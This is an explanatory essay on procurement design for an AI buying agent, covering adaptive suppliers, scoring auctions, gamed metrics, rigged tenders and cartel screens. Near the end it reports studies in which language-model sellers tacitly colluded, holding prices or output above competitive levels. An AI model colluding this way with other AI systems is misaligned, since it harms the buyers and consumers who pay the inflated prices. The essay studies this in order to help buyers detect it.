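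Telling the experts to care about fairness cut undertreatment to less than 5%. A principal can't write its suppliers' instructions, but it could tell its own agent to drop any expert that took its money and left the problem unsolved. The experiment didn't test a customer with that instruction.

### How many good deliveries are enough?

Even an agent that punishes every failure may trust a supplier at the wrong moment. Suppose the agent places trial orders with a supplier, then decides whether to give that supplier one important order. It wants a supplier that delivers well at least 70% of the time, and it accepts a 5% risk of choosing one that has fallen below that rate. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* proves that no amount of past success is enough to keep the risk within 5% if the agent's decision to stop testing depends only on results the supplier also sees.

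Suppose one supplier always delivers well 80% of the time, while another does the same until the agent's rule ends the trials, then drops to 50%. Both produce the same kind of record during the trials, so the agent is equally likely to choose either. If it chooses the second at most 5% of the time, it must turn down the steady one at least 95% of the time. Tossing a coin over the final choice doesn't help, because the second supplier has already dropped by then.

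The agent therefore has to make its stopping time partly random and keep the random part secret. The supplier can still guess a moment and drop its quality then, so the chance that the agent selects the supplier at any one moment can't exceed 5%. To have a 95% chance of eventually choosing a good supplier, the agent has to spread its choice over at least 19 moments.

The paper's method, called SPAR, does this as follows:

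1. The agent secretly draws a number between 0 and 1.
2. After each trial, it updates a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the results fit a supplier above the target than one exactly at it.
3. The ratio has a cap. Whenever a good result would push it over the cap, the agent adds the excess to a running total.
4. The agent chooses the supplier when the total reaches the secret number.

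The total rises by at most 0.05 per trial, and only when the evidence reaches a new high. Once quality falls below the target, new highs become rare and the total tends to stop rising.

This protection requires many more trials. For a target *q*, a supplier that starts Δ above it and an accepted error of ε, the number needed is roughly

*q*(1 − *q*) / (εΔ²),

compared with *q*(1 − *q*) ln(1/ε) / Δ² if the agent knows that suppliers never change. With a target of 0.7, a margin of 0.1 and an error of 0.05, the formulas give about 420 trials and 63. Reducing the error to 0.01 raises them to 2,100 and 97. These numbers show only how the cost grows, because the formulas leave out constant factors and the theorem covers margins only up to 0.0375 at this target. The agent has to pay the higher cost even if the supplier turns out to be steady, since it can't know that in advance.

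The supplier's margin also has to last through the trials. In the example, its success rate could fall by no more than about 0.02 percentage points per trial, again ignoring constants. If the rate can fall much faster, no method can both avoid bad suppliers and reliably choose good ones.

Longer testing can even make the choice worse. The researchers replayed recorded rock-paper-scissors matches between 21 people and a bot that learns its opponent's habits, and used their method to look for a strategy that would still win at least 55% of the time. The method chose one correctly in 8.8% of replays when it had 80 more rounds, but in only 1.6% when it had 200, because it then spent 32 rounds on its first test instead of 2, and the bot learned the strategy in the meantime. The other methods they compared did worse with either number of rounds.

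At one order a week, the bracket buyer would need eight years to run 420 trials. The guarantee also assumes that once a supplier's quality falls below the target, it stays below it for as long as the agent keeps buying. A supplier that cheats on every fifth order and works carefully in between breaks that assumption.

Keeping the timing of the important order secret helps only if the supplier can't recognise that order when it arrives. If it is ten times the usual size, the supplier knows the trials are over before it chooses the steel. The agent could split it into orders of the usual size, but would probably lose the bulk discount.

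## What do scoring auctions show about suppliers who know the rule?

An agent can limit gaming by keeping parts of its rule secret, but many public buyers disclose theirs. In a scoring auction, the buyer publishes a formula that combines price and quality into one number, and the offer with the highest score wins. These auctions therefore show how suppliers respond to a rule they know. *Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) reports that by 2003, 38 American states ranked bids for large highway projects on price plus a charge for each day of construction.

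### One number for each supplier

Suppose an agent scores each offer as

*aq* − *p*,

where *q* is quality, *p* is price and *a* is the weight on quality. Quality costs the supplier *q*²/2. The supplier keeps raising quality as long as an extra unit adds more to its score than to its cost, so it stops at *q* = *a*. With a weight of 4, it supplies a quality of 4 at a cost of 8. If it charges exactly 8, it scores 16 − 8 = 8.

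Asker and Cantillon call this number the supplier's pseudotype. It is the best score the supplier can offer without making a loss:

*k* = max<sub>*q*</sub> [φ(*q*) − *c*(*q*)],

where φ(*q*) is the points for quality and *c*(*q*) is its cost. They prove that nothing else about a supplier affects the outcome, even if one firm is good at speed and another at durability. Each supplier chooses its quality by looking only at the formula and its own costs, and competition then determines the price. The proof requires a score that falls in a straight line as the price rises. In most auction formats, it also requires suppliers' private costs to be independent of each other.

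### Why a buyer may reward quality less than it values it

The economist Yeon-Koo Che showed in 1993 that a buyer may gain by committing to a formula that underrates quality. Suppose each unit of quality is worth 6 to the principal. Supplier A can produce quality *q* at a cost of *q*²/2 and supplier B at a cost of *q*², but the agent doesn't know which is which. The supplier with the best score wins but only has to match the best score its rival could offer.

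| | Weight of 6 | Weight of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality from A, the winner | 6 | 4 |
| Best score B can offer | 9 | 4 |
| Price | 27 | 12 |
| A's profit | 9 | 4 |
| Principal's payoff | 9 | 12 |

A earns a profit because it can produce quality more cheaply than B, and a lower weight on quality reduces that profit. The principal loses some quality but saves more on the price. If B were as efficient as A, neither would make a profit, and the honest weight of 6 would give the principal a payoff of 18, compared with 16 at the lower weight.

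A simpler alternative is to set a minimum quality and pick the cheapest offer that meets it. In this example, the best minimum is 3, which gives the principal 9. A would deliver exactly 3 even though it could provide higher quality cheaply. Asker and Cantillon prove that scoring auctions are always better for the buyer than price-only auctions with minimum standards.

The agent gains from underrating quality only if it follows the scoring rule it announced. If suppliers expect it to pick whichever offer the principal prefers, they will design their offers for the principal's true weight of 6. Procurement law often binds a public buyer to its published formula. Asker and Cantillon suggest that a private buyer could commit to its formula by signing a contract with the bidders or by building trust over many auctions.

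### Paying for something worthless

Now suppose the agent has mistakenly learned to reward an attribute *m*, such as glossy paperwork, that is worth nothing to the principal. It costs suppliers *m*²/2, and the score becomes

*aq* + *bm* − *p*.

Suppliers provide *q* = *a* and *m* = *b*. In the table, each unit of quality is worth 4 to the principal, the agent correctly sets *a* to 4, and two equally good suppliers push the price down to cost.

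| Weight on the worthless attribute | Price | Winning score | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

A weight of 2 adds 2 to the cost that the price must cover. The winning score also rises by 2, so if an agent monitors its own scores, its deals will appear to be getting better. Checking deliveries won't reveal the mistake either, because the quality is still 4.

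Small mistakes cost little, but the cost grows with the square of the weight and also rises if the attribute becomes cheaper to produce. If new software halves the cost of *m*, suppliers provide twice as much and spend 4 on it instead of 2. Their spending stops rising only when the attribute reaches a natural limit, as reply speed does.

The mistake can also change who wins. Suppose a workshop can score 8 on quality and price, and a larger rival only 6. The rival can produce *m* at half the usual cost, which adds 4 to its best score, while the workshop can't produce any. The rival wins by matching the workshop's 8 points. All 8 of its points come from *m*, which is worthless to the principal, so the principal's payoff is zero. Without the mistake, the workshop would have won and the principal would have received 6.

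### A utility that scored past performance

Acea supplies electricity and water to about 1.6 million customers around Rome. It used to award electricity grid maintenance on price alone, but after several fatal accidents it decided to score suppliers' past work too. Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, who helped design part of the scheme, studied its results in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (2023).

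Acea's engineers listed 136 items for inspectors to check, such as materials, machinery, site safety and the legal status of workers. They gave each item a weight from 2 to 10. Randomly assigned teams visited randomly chosen sites and marked each item they could inspect, about 34 per visit, as compliant or not. A supplier's rating was its weighted share of compliant items over the previous 12 months.

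Inspections began in October 2007, when Acea told suppliers only that it was modernising its audits. In December, it announced that future auctions would use the score

0.75 × (discount from the reserve price) + 0.25 × (rating),

where the reserve price is the most Acea would pay. Three points of rating were therefore worth one point of discount. Raising a rating from 25% to 90% was worth almost 22 points of discount, about the same as the average winning discount before the announcement.

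Compliance rose from 25% before the announcement to more than 80% before the first scoring auction in May 2010, then levelled off at about 90%. Prices fell at first, as winning discounts grew by about 6% of the reserve price compared with auctions at other utilities while suppliers were building their ratings. Acea could inspect only suppliers that had contracts, so suppliers had a reason to bid low to win work. Once nearly all of them had good ratings, discounts shrank by about the same amount. Prices did not change significantly over the whole period from the announcement to the first scoring auction.

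To explain how Acea got better work without paying more, Andreyanov and colleagues use a model in which suppliers differ in both cost and quality. In a price-only auction, a cheap firm can easily beat a careful but expensive one. A scoring auction makes them closer rivals, so both may have to accept less profit. The researchers estimate that scoring cut the winner's profit by about 12%, or €1,100 per auction.

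### Improvement or aiming at the measure?

Acea's suppliers paid attention to the formula. The items with the highest weights went from least to most likely to be compliant. Items that engineers considered quick to fix, such as helmets and warning signs, were also more likely to be compliant after the announcement. An early version of the study, Decarolis, Pacini and Spagnolo's *Contractors' Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (2016), also found larger gains on items with higher weights.

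This pattern alone doesn't show that suppliers gamed the ratings. In the theory, suppliers do more of whatever carries more weight, whether or not it is useful. If Acea gave the highest weights to what mattered most, the suppliers were doing what Acea wanted.

Results outside the ratings are better evidence. Blackouts became fewer and shorter compared with those at other utilities, which cut each customer's time without power by about 43 minutes a year. (The paper prints "hours", but its estimated benefit of €6.6 million a year is consistent only with minutes.) Leakage did not improve in Acea's water business, where the company had not introduced the ratings. Delays and cost overruns on the electricity contracts did not get worse, so suppliers don't seem to have neglected unscored parts of the job. Still, this is one company, and blackouts have many causes.

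The estimated safety benefit of €3.5 million to €5.3 million a year is weaker evidence because it assumes that every violation adds a small, fixed risk of a fatal accident. The estimate would be the same if suppliers had only learned to look safe during inspections.

Much of the gain was probably real improvement, partly because inspectors looked at the work itself. For example, they checked whether workers wore helmets, which was part of what Acea wanted.

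But as suppliers improved, the ratings became less useful for choosing between them. In 34 of the scoring auctions, every bidder was rated above 76%. Winners averaged 89.9% and all bidders 87.8%, a difference worth only 0.7 points of discount. The ratings still gave suppliers a reason to maintain their standards.

Acea returned to price-only auctions in June 2011, after about a year of scoring auctions. Bidders had strongly opposed the scoring, and it was unclear whether European law allowed a buyer to score a bidder's past performance instead of its offer. Compliance stayed at about 90% for years afterwards, but by then Acea had given inspectors the power to stop work over major violations, so suppliers had another reason to comply.

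### Bidding on the buyer's mistakes

A supplier that knows more than the buyer about the quantities involved can also exploit a formula. Athey and Levin's *Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions* (2001) studied sales in which logging firms bid a price for each species of tree. The Forest Service ranks the bids using its own estimate of how much of each species is present, but the winner pays for what it actually cuts.

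Suppose the Forest Service estimates equal amounts of Douglas fir and hemlock, while a firm believes that 60% is Douglas fir. A bid of $100 for each species has the same average as a bid of $50 for Douglas fir and $150 for hemlock. But the firm expects to pay an average of $100 with the first bid and $90 with the second.

An agent that buys at unit prices has the same problem in reverse. Suppose it expects 100 standard deliveries and 100 urgent ones, but a supplier correctly expects 60 and 140. The supplier could charge €10 for every delivery, or €4 for standard deliveries and €16 for urgent ones. The agent estimates a bill of €2,000 either way, but the second offer costs €2,480. The higher price for urgent deliveries also gives the supplier a reason to make more deliveries urgent, for example by letting stocks run low.

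Athey and Levin compared bids with the timber that firms later cut in 697 sales in Oregon and Washington. The government's estimate of the species mix was off by more than five percentage points in 45% of the sales. Winners had shifted their bids in the profitable direction in 58% of sales, significantly more than the 50% expected by chance. They were more likely to do so when the estimate was further off. On average, they paid about $3.50 less per thousand board feet than they had bid, on bids averaging $125.

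Competition among bidders limited the government's loss. When the government's estimate was off by an additional five points, the gap between bid and payment grew by about $4, but the winning bid also rose by about $3.20. The government lost only about $0.76, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The bidders inspected the forest themselves, so several could spot the same error and compete to profit from it. If only one supplier knows the true quantities, it can keep most of the gain.

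The Forest Service later limited how far firms could skew their bids. From 1993, the ratio of bid to reserve price for any species could be at most twice the ratio for the whole bid.

### Rules written for a favourite

Sometimes a corrupt official deliberately puts a worthless attribute into the scoring formula. In *Rigging the Scores*, Chen (2024) examined public procurement in one Chinese province from 2006 to 2021, including a fertiliser contract from 2013. An open auction there needed at least three bidders to be valid.

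| Company | Quality score (out of 70) | Price score (out of 30) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68.4 | 29.9 | 98.3 |
| B | 21.2 | 30.0 | 51.2 |
| C | 17.2 | 29.5 | 46.7 |

The official in charge later confessed to tailoring the criteria. Company A admitted promising a 5% kickback.

Chen looks for such cases by estimating each supplier's pseudotype. In a competitive auction, a winner has no reason to score far above the best its rivals could offer, because it could have charged more and still won. Chen's model allows for "unrelated quality", which does the buyer no good and which only the favoured firm can supply. Serious rivals see the requirement and stay away, while others submit weak bids to make up the numbers. (Detecting that kind of cooperation is a separate problem.)

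Over 65% of the auctions showed signs of tailored criteria. These signs are statistical and depend on the model of competitive bidding, so they don't prove corruption in any single case. But Chen also asked five procurement experts to review 500 tenders without seeing the bidders or results. When the model flagged an auction, there was a 91% chance that the experts also saw signs of tailoring. Chen estimates that removing the unnecessary criteria would lower winning prices by 18% and raise quality by 3%.

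A learned rule could favour a supplier without any corruption, for example by rewarding the packaging or invoice format of the firm that made most of the good deliveries in the agent's log. Rivals would then have to copy those details or cut their prices to compete.

### Do track records shut out newcomers?

A new supplier has no past performance to score. *Reputation and Entry in Procurement* (Butler, Carbone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters in a laboratory game with three contracts. Two established firms can bid on all three, and a more efficient newcomer can bid only on the last. High quality costs an established firm 2, and low quality costs it 1.5. If a firm delivers high quality and wins the next contract, it receives double its bid.

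The newcomer can deliver low quality for 0.125, and earns 1 if it stays out. An established firm with the bonus can bid 0.75 on the last contract, receive 1.5 and break even. The newcomer has to bid about the same to win, so whether it enters depends on the bonus it starts with.

| Newcomer's payment | Receives on a bid of 0.75 | Profit | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its bid | 0.75 | 0.625 | Stay out |
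| 1.5 times its bid | 1.125 | 1 | Either |
| Double its bid | 1.5 | 1.375 | Enter |

The players behaved broadly as this calculation suggests. Compared with a game without ratings, newcomers entered less often when they started with no bonus and more often when they started with a positive one. Quality remained as high as when only established firms could earn a bonus. The published version, *Past performance and entry in procurement* (2020), adds that a well-designed system can achieve this without raising the buyer's costs.

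The experiment shows that ratings need not keep newcomers out, but it doesn't show how newcomers would behave once they are in. The game ends after the newcomer's first contract, so the newcomer never has a reason to deliver high quality.

Acea gave new bidders, and any supplier with fewer than seven inspections in the past year, the average rating of the others in the auction. A supplier with a low rating could therefore gain by setting up a new company. If the average were 88%, a supplier rated 60% would gain 28 points, which were worth about nine points of discount. Acea's checks on newcomers' finances and experience would have made this harder.

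After Acea's announcement, only three new suppliers bid, and 36 of the 70 that had bid before did not bid again. Andreyanov and colleagues found that the departures were gradual, with no sharp rise at the announcement, so the ratings may not have caused them.

### When the rule is learned and keeps changing

Auction theory usually assumes that the buyer knows what it wants, announces a scoring formula and sticks to it. An agent that refits its rule after each batch of deliveries can't be relied on to do any of these things.

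In the example with suppliers A and B, the principal gained 3 by committing to a weight of 4 on quality when quality was worth 6. An agent that learns from outcomes will discover this and raise the weight to 6. Suppliers that expect the change will plan for a weight of 6 from the start. The principal can keep the gain only by preventing the agent from acting on what it learns.

Mistaken weights also cost more when they fluctuate. In the earlier example, a steady weight of 2 on the worthless attribute costs the principal 2 per contract. If the weight alternates between 0 and 4 and suppliers adjust to each change, the cost alternates between 0 and 8, for an average of 4.

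Changing rules also discourage suppliers from investing in quality before they bid. *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design* (Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev, 2024) studies quality, such as past performance, that every bidder has to pay for in advance, even if it loses. In the model, suppliers invest less when there are more bidders, because each has a smaller chance of winning. The best scoring formula may reward quality more or less strongly than Che's, and a buyer may do best by favouring one supplier, so that several firms don't all pay for the same investment.

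Suppliers have much less reason to invest in quality if the rule may change at the next refit. The effect is similar to that of a smaller chance of winning. Suppose the weight on quality is 4 and a supplier expects to win half the time. If quality costs *q*²/2 in advance, the supplier will choose a quality of 2. If it also thinks there is only a 50% chance that the agent will still reward quality when it bids, it will choose 1. By contrast, after five public meetings about the new formula, Acea's suppliers improved for more than two years before the first scoring auction.

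An agent can learn to estimate quantities more accurately by recording how many urgent deliveries it actually needs. Better estimates leave suppliers less to gain from skewed prices.

Whether the agent should publish its current weights depends on how accurate they are. Asker and Cantillon compare scoring auctions with "beauty contests", in which suppliers know that the buyer cares about quality but not how much. The buyer does at least as well with a scoring auction when bidding is open, and better when bids are sealed and the winner only has to match the second-best score. But this comparison assumes that the buyer knows its own preferences. If an agent publishes a mistaken weight, every supplier can see how to exploit it. Publication also lets other people find the mistake. Chen's experts could spot tailored criteria by reading the tender documents, which would have been impossible if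 the criteria had existed only in a model's weights.

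## Can the agent detect suppliers who coordinate?

An agent usually judges a price by comparing it with what other suppliers charge, which doesn't work when the suppliers have agreed on their bids. Suppose competition would bring the price of a box of brackets to €80, but four suppliers agree to bid €96, €97, €99 and €100. The agent buys at €96 and has zero regret, because every other supplier would have charged more. Trying the others only confirms this. The agent then records €96 as a normal price, so a newcomer's honest offer of €82 may look suspicious.

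Economists call a group of suppliers who coordinate a cartel, and their cooperation collusion. The two suppliers worth 1 and 0.8 per order acted like a cartel when they shared the agent's business and passed nothing on to it. To detect a cartel, the agent has to study all the bids, including the losing ones. A screen is a statistical test that flags bidding patterns hard to explain by competition.

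### Bids that bunch together

Competing firms have different costs and information, so their bids tend to spread out. A cartel's losing bids are only for show, and members often place them close together near the buyer's price limit. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Swiss competition authority opened an investigation of construction firms with the help of two measures of spread. The first is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average. A low value is suspicious. The second is the gap between the two lowest bids divided by the standard deviation of the losing bids. A high value suggests that the losers bunched together to leave a clear winner.

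The table applies both measures to three hypothetical sets of bids.

| | Bids (€) | Coefficient of variation | Winning margin ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing firms | 80, 84, 89, 95 | 7.4% | 0.7 |
| Cartel that bunches all its bids | 96, 97, 99, 100 | 1.9% | 0.7 |
| Cartel with a clear winner | 92, 98, 99, 100 | 3.7% | 6.0 |

An agent catches only the first cartel if it flags any coefficient of variation below 3%, and only the second if it flags any winning margin ratio above 3. Neither flag proves collusion, since firms that buy the same steel and run the same machines may arrive at similar prices independently.

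### Winners that take turns

Cartel members often take turns winning so that each gets a share. With four equally strong suppliers, there is a 9% chance that four orders in a row go to four different firms by luck. If the next eight orders repeat that sequence twice, luck is a poor explanation, because the chance of that is one in 65,536.

Suppliers can also take turns winning without coordinating. A supplier that has just won a large order has little spare capacity and bids high on the next one, while rivals with idle machines bid low. Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2019), in *Using Close Bids to Detect Cartels in Procurement Auctions*, distinguish collusion from competition by looking only at auctions where the winning and losing bids were very close. If firms compete, chance largely determines which of two nearly equal bids is lower, so narrow winners and narrow losers should have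 about the same amount of work already under contract. If the narrow winners consistently have less, the firms have probably arranged the result.

### Missing close bids

Sometimes there are hardly any close auctions to study. *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2021) found this in about 7,100 Japanese public works auctions that cities held between 2004 and 2018, and in about 78,000 that a national ministry held between 2001 and 2006. The paper measured the gap between each bid and the best rival bid as a share of the reserve price. Very few bids won or lost by a tiny amount, even though half of the losing bids in the city auctions lost by 2% of the reserve price or less.

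A competing firm would not leave such a gap, because it could raise its bids slightly and still win. Let *D*(ρ) be the share of auctions that a firm would have won if it had raised all its bids by a fraction ρ. If the firm competes, then on average

(1 + ρ) *D*(ρ) ≤ *D*(0).

If a firm that won 200 auctions was competing, bidding 1% more should have lost it at least two of them, because otherwise it could have earned more revenue while doing no more work. The real number should usually be higher. If the firm's costs are 90% of its bid, raising the bid by 1% raises its profit per contract from 10% to 11% of the original bid, so it should have lost at least 18 of the 200. The test uses two because that minimum holds whatever the firm's costs are.

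The researchers also considered lower bids. In the city of Tsuchiura, cutting a bid by 2% would have raised a firm's chance of winning from 22.6% to 66.2%. A firm with high costs might reasonably pass up that chance, but then it should have wanted to raise its bids, and a raise of 0.08% would have lost it almost nothing. Few cost levels can explain why a firm would neither cut nor raise its bids. If firms earned a markup of at least 2.5%, at most 40% of the Tsuchiura bids could have been competitive, with 95% confidence.

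Japan's competition authority accused four groups of firms in the national data of bid-rigging, which makes it possible to check whether the gap reflects collusion. In three of the groups, the gap disappeared after the investigation began. It remained among the makers of prestressed concrete, who at first denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for some time. The gap was also much weaker among bids below 80% of the reserve price, where collusion is less likely.

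The screen misses a lot of non-competitive bidding when it pools honest and dishonest firms. Across all the city or national auctions, the test for higher bids alone detected very little of it. A cartel that knows about this test could easily pass it by having a loser bid within 1% of the winner in a few auctions out of every hundred, but it would then risk failing the test for lower bids.

### When a screen helps the cartel

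Colluding firms change their bids when they learn what reveals their collusion. In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023) showed evidence of illegal bid-rigging to a randomly chosen group of Japanese firms. Afterwards, the researchers' test no longer detected collusion in those firms' bids, but other evidence suggested that the firms had continued to collude.

A badly designed screen can make collusion easier. A sudden price change is a common warning sign because it may mean that a cartel has formed or collapsed. Suppose two suppliers have costs of €80 per order and the agent will pay at most €100. If they share the orders at €100, each earns an average of €10 per order. Each values profit on the next order at only 40% of profit on this one, so sharing this order and all later ones is worth about €16.70 to each. Undercutting the other supplier earns nearly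 €20 at once, followed by a price war in which neither earns anything. Each supplier therefore prefers to cheat, and the cartel fails.

Now suppose the agent reports its suppliers to the authorities whenever the price jumps by more than €5, and a report costs each supplier €50. A supplier that cheats still gets its €20, but the price war triggers a report on the next order. It values that future €50 loss at €20 today, so cheating earns it nothing. Both suppliers now stick to €100. Ortner and colleagues give a similar example, in which the cartel uses the threat of an investigation to discipline its members.

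### Tests that a competing firm always passes

Ortner and colleagues propose using only tests they call safe. A test is safe if a competitive firm's chance of passing approaches 100% as the data grow, in every market the tester considers possible and even when all the other firms collude. A firm is competitive if each of its bids is the most profitable one for that auction, given what it knows and how the others bid.

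Safe tests cannot help a cartel because any member can leave, bid in its own interest, and pass no matter what the others do. The test for sudden price changes is unsafe because an honest firm caught in a cartel's price war also fails it. The two Swiss measures are probably unsafe as well, since they apply to a whole auction and might flag an honest firm that bid against three cartel members.

Safe versions test each firm separately. The missing-bids test is one, and the researchers also describe a safe test for bids that are too close. It relies on the cost of preparing a bid, which one study of Californian highway contracts put at 2.2% to 3.9% of the estimated cost of the work. Suppose it is 3% of the reserve price. A firm that pays this much to bid must expect a worthwhile profit from winning, so if it often lost narrowly, it would do better to bid slightly less. The share of its bids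 that lose by less than Δ can therefore be at most Δ divided by the preparation cost. If Δ is 0.3% of the reserve price, the limit is one bid in ten.

An agent can also make an unsafe screen safe by flagging a firm only if it fails a safe test as well. The agent could quickly check the spread of bids on every order and run the slower safe test only on suspicious cases.

Cartels that survive a safe test will have learned to pass it, so a lack of alarms doesn't show that suppliers are competing. But to pass, they may have to accept a lower price, which can be enough to break up the cartel. Suppose two suppliers bid for an order that brings in up to €100 above production costs. Each spends €5 preparing a bid and values the next order's profit at 52.8% of this one's.

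| Cartel price | Average profit per order | Value of staying in the cartel | Profit from cheating once |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | €45 | €95.3 | €95 |
| €90 | €40 | €84.7 | €85 |

If suppliers have to charge €90 on average to avoid close bids near €100, each prefers to cheat and the cartel collapses. If the suppliers were more patient, the cartel would survive but earn less.

Ortner and colleagues see signs of adaptation in about 400 auctions in Tsuchiura between 2007 and 2009, where earlier research had found collusion. Bidders avoided both close bids and winning bids near the reserve price, as a cartel would if it wanted to escape a test for close bids. This created the gap that the missing-bids test detects. The researchers call the evidence suggestive and note that the gap could instead arise because a mediator coordinates the cartel's bids. Nothing in the data shows that the firms knew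 about any screen.

### Scores that a cartel can't predict

A buyer can make it harder for cartel members to detect cheating by each other, instead of trying to detect the cartel itself. *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) studies a change at Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transportation, the country's largest buyer of construction work. Before 2005, the ministry gave almost every contract to the lowest bidder. It then gradually switched to scoring bids by dividing a quality mark by the price. A proposal that just meets the requirements gets a mark of 100, and evaluators add points for extras such as less disruption to traffic. The ministry publishes the prices and marks but not the proposals.

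A cartel member that is supposed to lose can now cheat without changing its price, by secretly submitting a better proposal. The others see only its mark, which depends partly on the evaluators' judgement. Suppose one member in ten cheats by submitting an ambitious proposal, while the rest submit basic ones. If evaluators give a high mark to 80% of ambitious proposals and 20% of basic ones, only 31% of the high marks belong to cheats. A cartel that punished every high mark would mostly punish loyal members, but cheating would be profitable if high marks went unpunished.

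| | Lowest price wins | Best score wins |
|---|---|---|
| Number of auctions | 83,116 | 11,618 |
| Winning bid, share of reserve price | 94.7% | 89.5% |
| Same, contracts above ¥200 million | 96.0% | 88.0% |

Much of this difference comes from variation in the types of contracts, the firms and the dates. After accounting for these, the researchers estimate that scoring lowered winning bids by about two percentage points. They would expect scoring to raise prices where firms compete, because firms spend more on quality. Prices did rise by about four points among the tenth of firms that had bid lowest before the change, although that estimate is imprecise. Prices fell among the firms that had bid higher. Earlier work by the same group found evidence of collusion for 24 of 30 top firms.

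Scoring seems to have disrupted the cartels' plans for contracts that came up every year. In price-only auctions, firms that won narrowly were about 51 percentage points more likely to be the previous year's winner than firms that lost narrowly, which suggests that the cartels reserved contracts for whoever already had them. In scored auctions, the firms still arranged their prices to favour the previous winner, but among firms with nearly equal scores, previous winners had no advantage.

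Prices also fell more where marks were less predictable. An increase in the typical random variation in marks from 3 points to 9, roughly the difference between simple painting jobs and prestressed concrete, was associated with winning bids about 3.6 points lower. The researchers' theory suggests that unpredictability lowers prices only up to a point. A firm that cheats on the cartel gains little from a better proposal if marks are almost random, and the cartel can see who cheated if they are almost exact.

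The ministry introduced scoring for large contracts first, not at random, and prices were falling for all firms in these years. The comparisons control for the date and the firm, but they can't rule out every other cause. Still, other causes don't easily explain why prices fell most where marks were noisiest.

Unpredictable scores also cost the principal money. Suppose they send one order in ten to a supplier worth €10 less. That costs an average of €1 per order, so a two-point price cut, worth €2 on a €100 order, would still leave the principal €1 ahead. If the suppliers were already competing, the principal would lose the €1 with no price cut to offset it. Vague criteria can also hide favouritism like that which experts spotted in the published Chinese tenders. The ministry reduced this risk by using a committee whose members it kept secret, and the researchers warn that subjective scoring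 may backfire where corruption is a bigger problem than collusion.

An AI agent may also be too predictable for this method. If it marks proposals with a public language model and gives the same proposal nearly the same mark each time, a cartel can run the agreed proposal through its own copy of the model. A clearly different mark from the agent would show that a member had submitted something else. The agent would need marks that suppliers can't reproduce, perhaps based on private information about the principal's needs.

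### Collusion among AI sellers

In Affonso's simulation, a platform and its sellers learned to exploit an AI shopper together. AI sellers can also learn not to compete with each other, which can raise prices without any agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices directly. The models kept prices above the competitive level, according to the summary in Deshpande and Jacobson's *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026).

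Deshpande and Jacobson gave language models a different task, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and production costs nothing. At the Nash equilibrium, where each of two firms maximises its own profit given the other's output, they each produce 33.3 units, the price is 33.3 and each earns 1,111. If both limit their output to 25 units, the price rises to 50 and each earns 1,250, but either could then earn more by producing more.

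In the experiments, each model received its own past decisions, total output, prices and profits, but not the formula behind the market. It also chose how much to invest in cutting its costs. When language models competed with each other, they held back output, and prices sometimes reached 200% of the Nash level. (The abstract says 200% *above* that level, which would be three times the Nash level rather than twice.) Profits were generally higher too.

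Two findings suggest that the models were not simply bad at the task. GPT-4 in particular made good decisions against opponents that always played the Nash strategy or the best response to the last round. The models also chose nearly the best investment, which affected only their own costs, while their output was far from what a competing firm would choose. In markets with several firms, the medium-sized and large ones produced less than the Nash amount, while small ones produced about that amount or more. Making a few of the largest firms play best responses brought prices back to the competitive level.

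It is unclear how far this result applies to real markets. GPT-4 is an old model, and Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* that tests of algorithmic collusion often rely on long learning periods, similar sellers and assumptions about whether opponents will cooperate. But a buyer can't assume that suppliers compete just because they have never communicated. Some screens can still help, because a safe test checks whether a firm passed up an obvious profit, and the result doesn't depend on whether the firm agreed to do so.

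### When one seller breaks ranks

Tacit collusion may be fragile if some sellers don't take part. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies a market where the cheapest of *N* sellers wins each round, costs are zero and the highest possible price is 1. AI sellers keep the price at 1 by threatening to punish anyone who undercuts it. Then one seller's owner takes over from the AI and sets prices with a simple no-regret strategy.

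Suppose ten sellers had been sharing the profit equally, so each earned 0.1 per round. The AI sellers' threats must hold the new strategy's profit to about 0.1 as well, or that seller would have left the arrangement already. But a no-regret seller earns nearly as much as any fixed price would have brought. If its rivals all charged more than 0.5 in over 20% of rounds, it could have charged 0.5 and earned more than 0.1. By the same reasoning, they can all charge more than 0.2 in at most half the rounds. Adding up these limits for every price gives an average market price of roughly

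(ln *N* + 1) / *N*.

If *M* sellers switch to such strategies, the price is at most about *M*/*e*<sup>*M*−1</sup>, however many sellers there are and whatever the others do.

| One seller defects | Price | Several sellers defect | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sellers in the market | 0.85 | 2 defectors | 0.74 |
| 5 sellers | 0.52 | 3 defectors | 0.41 |
| 10 sellers | 0.33 | 4 defectors | 0.20 |
| 20 sellers | 0.20 | 5 defectors | 0.09 |

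An agent with ten suppliers might therefore gain a lot from one firm that sets its prices independently, but an agent with two would gain little. It also matters which seller defects, because the result for a single defector requires that seller to have earned no more than the median profit. Collina and colleagues construct a market where the most profitable seller defects and the price still stays close to 1.

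The result also depends on the AI sellers keeping their old strategies. If they notice the defection and adjust, they can let the independent seller win at a price just below 1, which keeps the market price high with any number of sellers. Language models that read the market before each decision may be able to adjust in this way.

### What a single buyer lacks

*Cartel screening is for companies, law firms, and economic consultancies* (Harrington, 2021) argues that private firms should look for cartels too. It divides the work of stopping cartels into detection, prosecution and conviction, and penalties. A buyer's agent can attempt detection, but it usually has much less data than a regulator.

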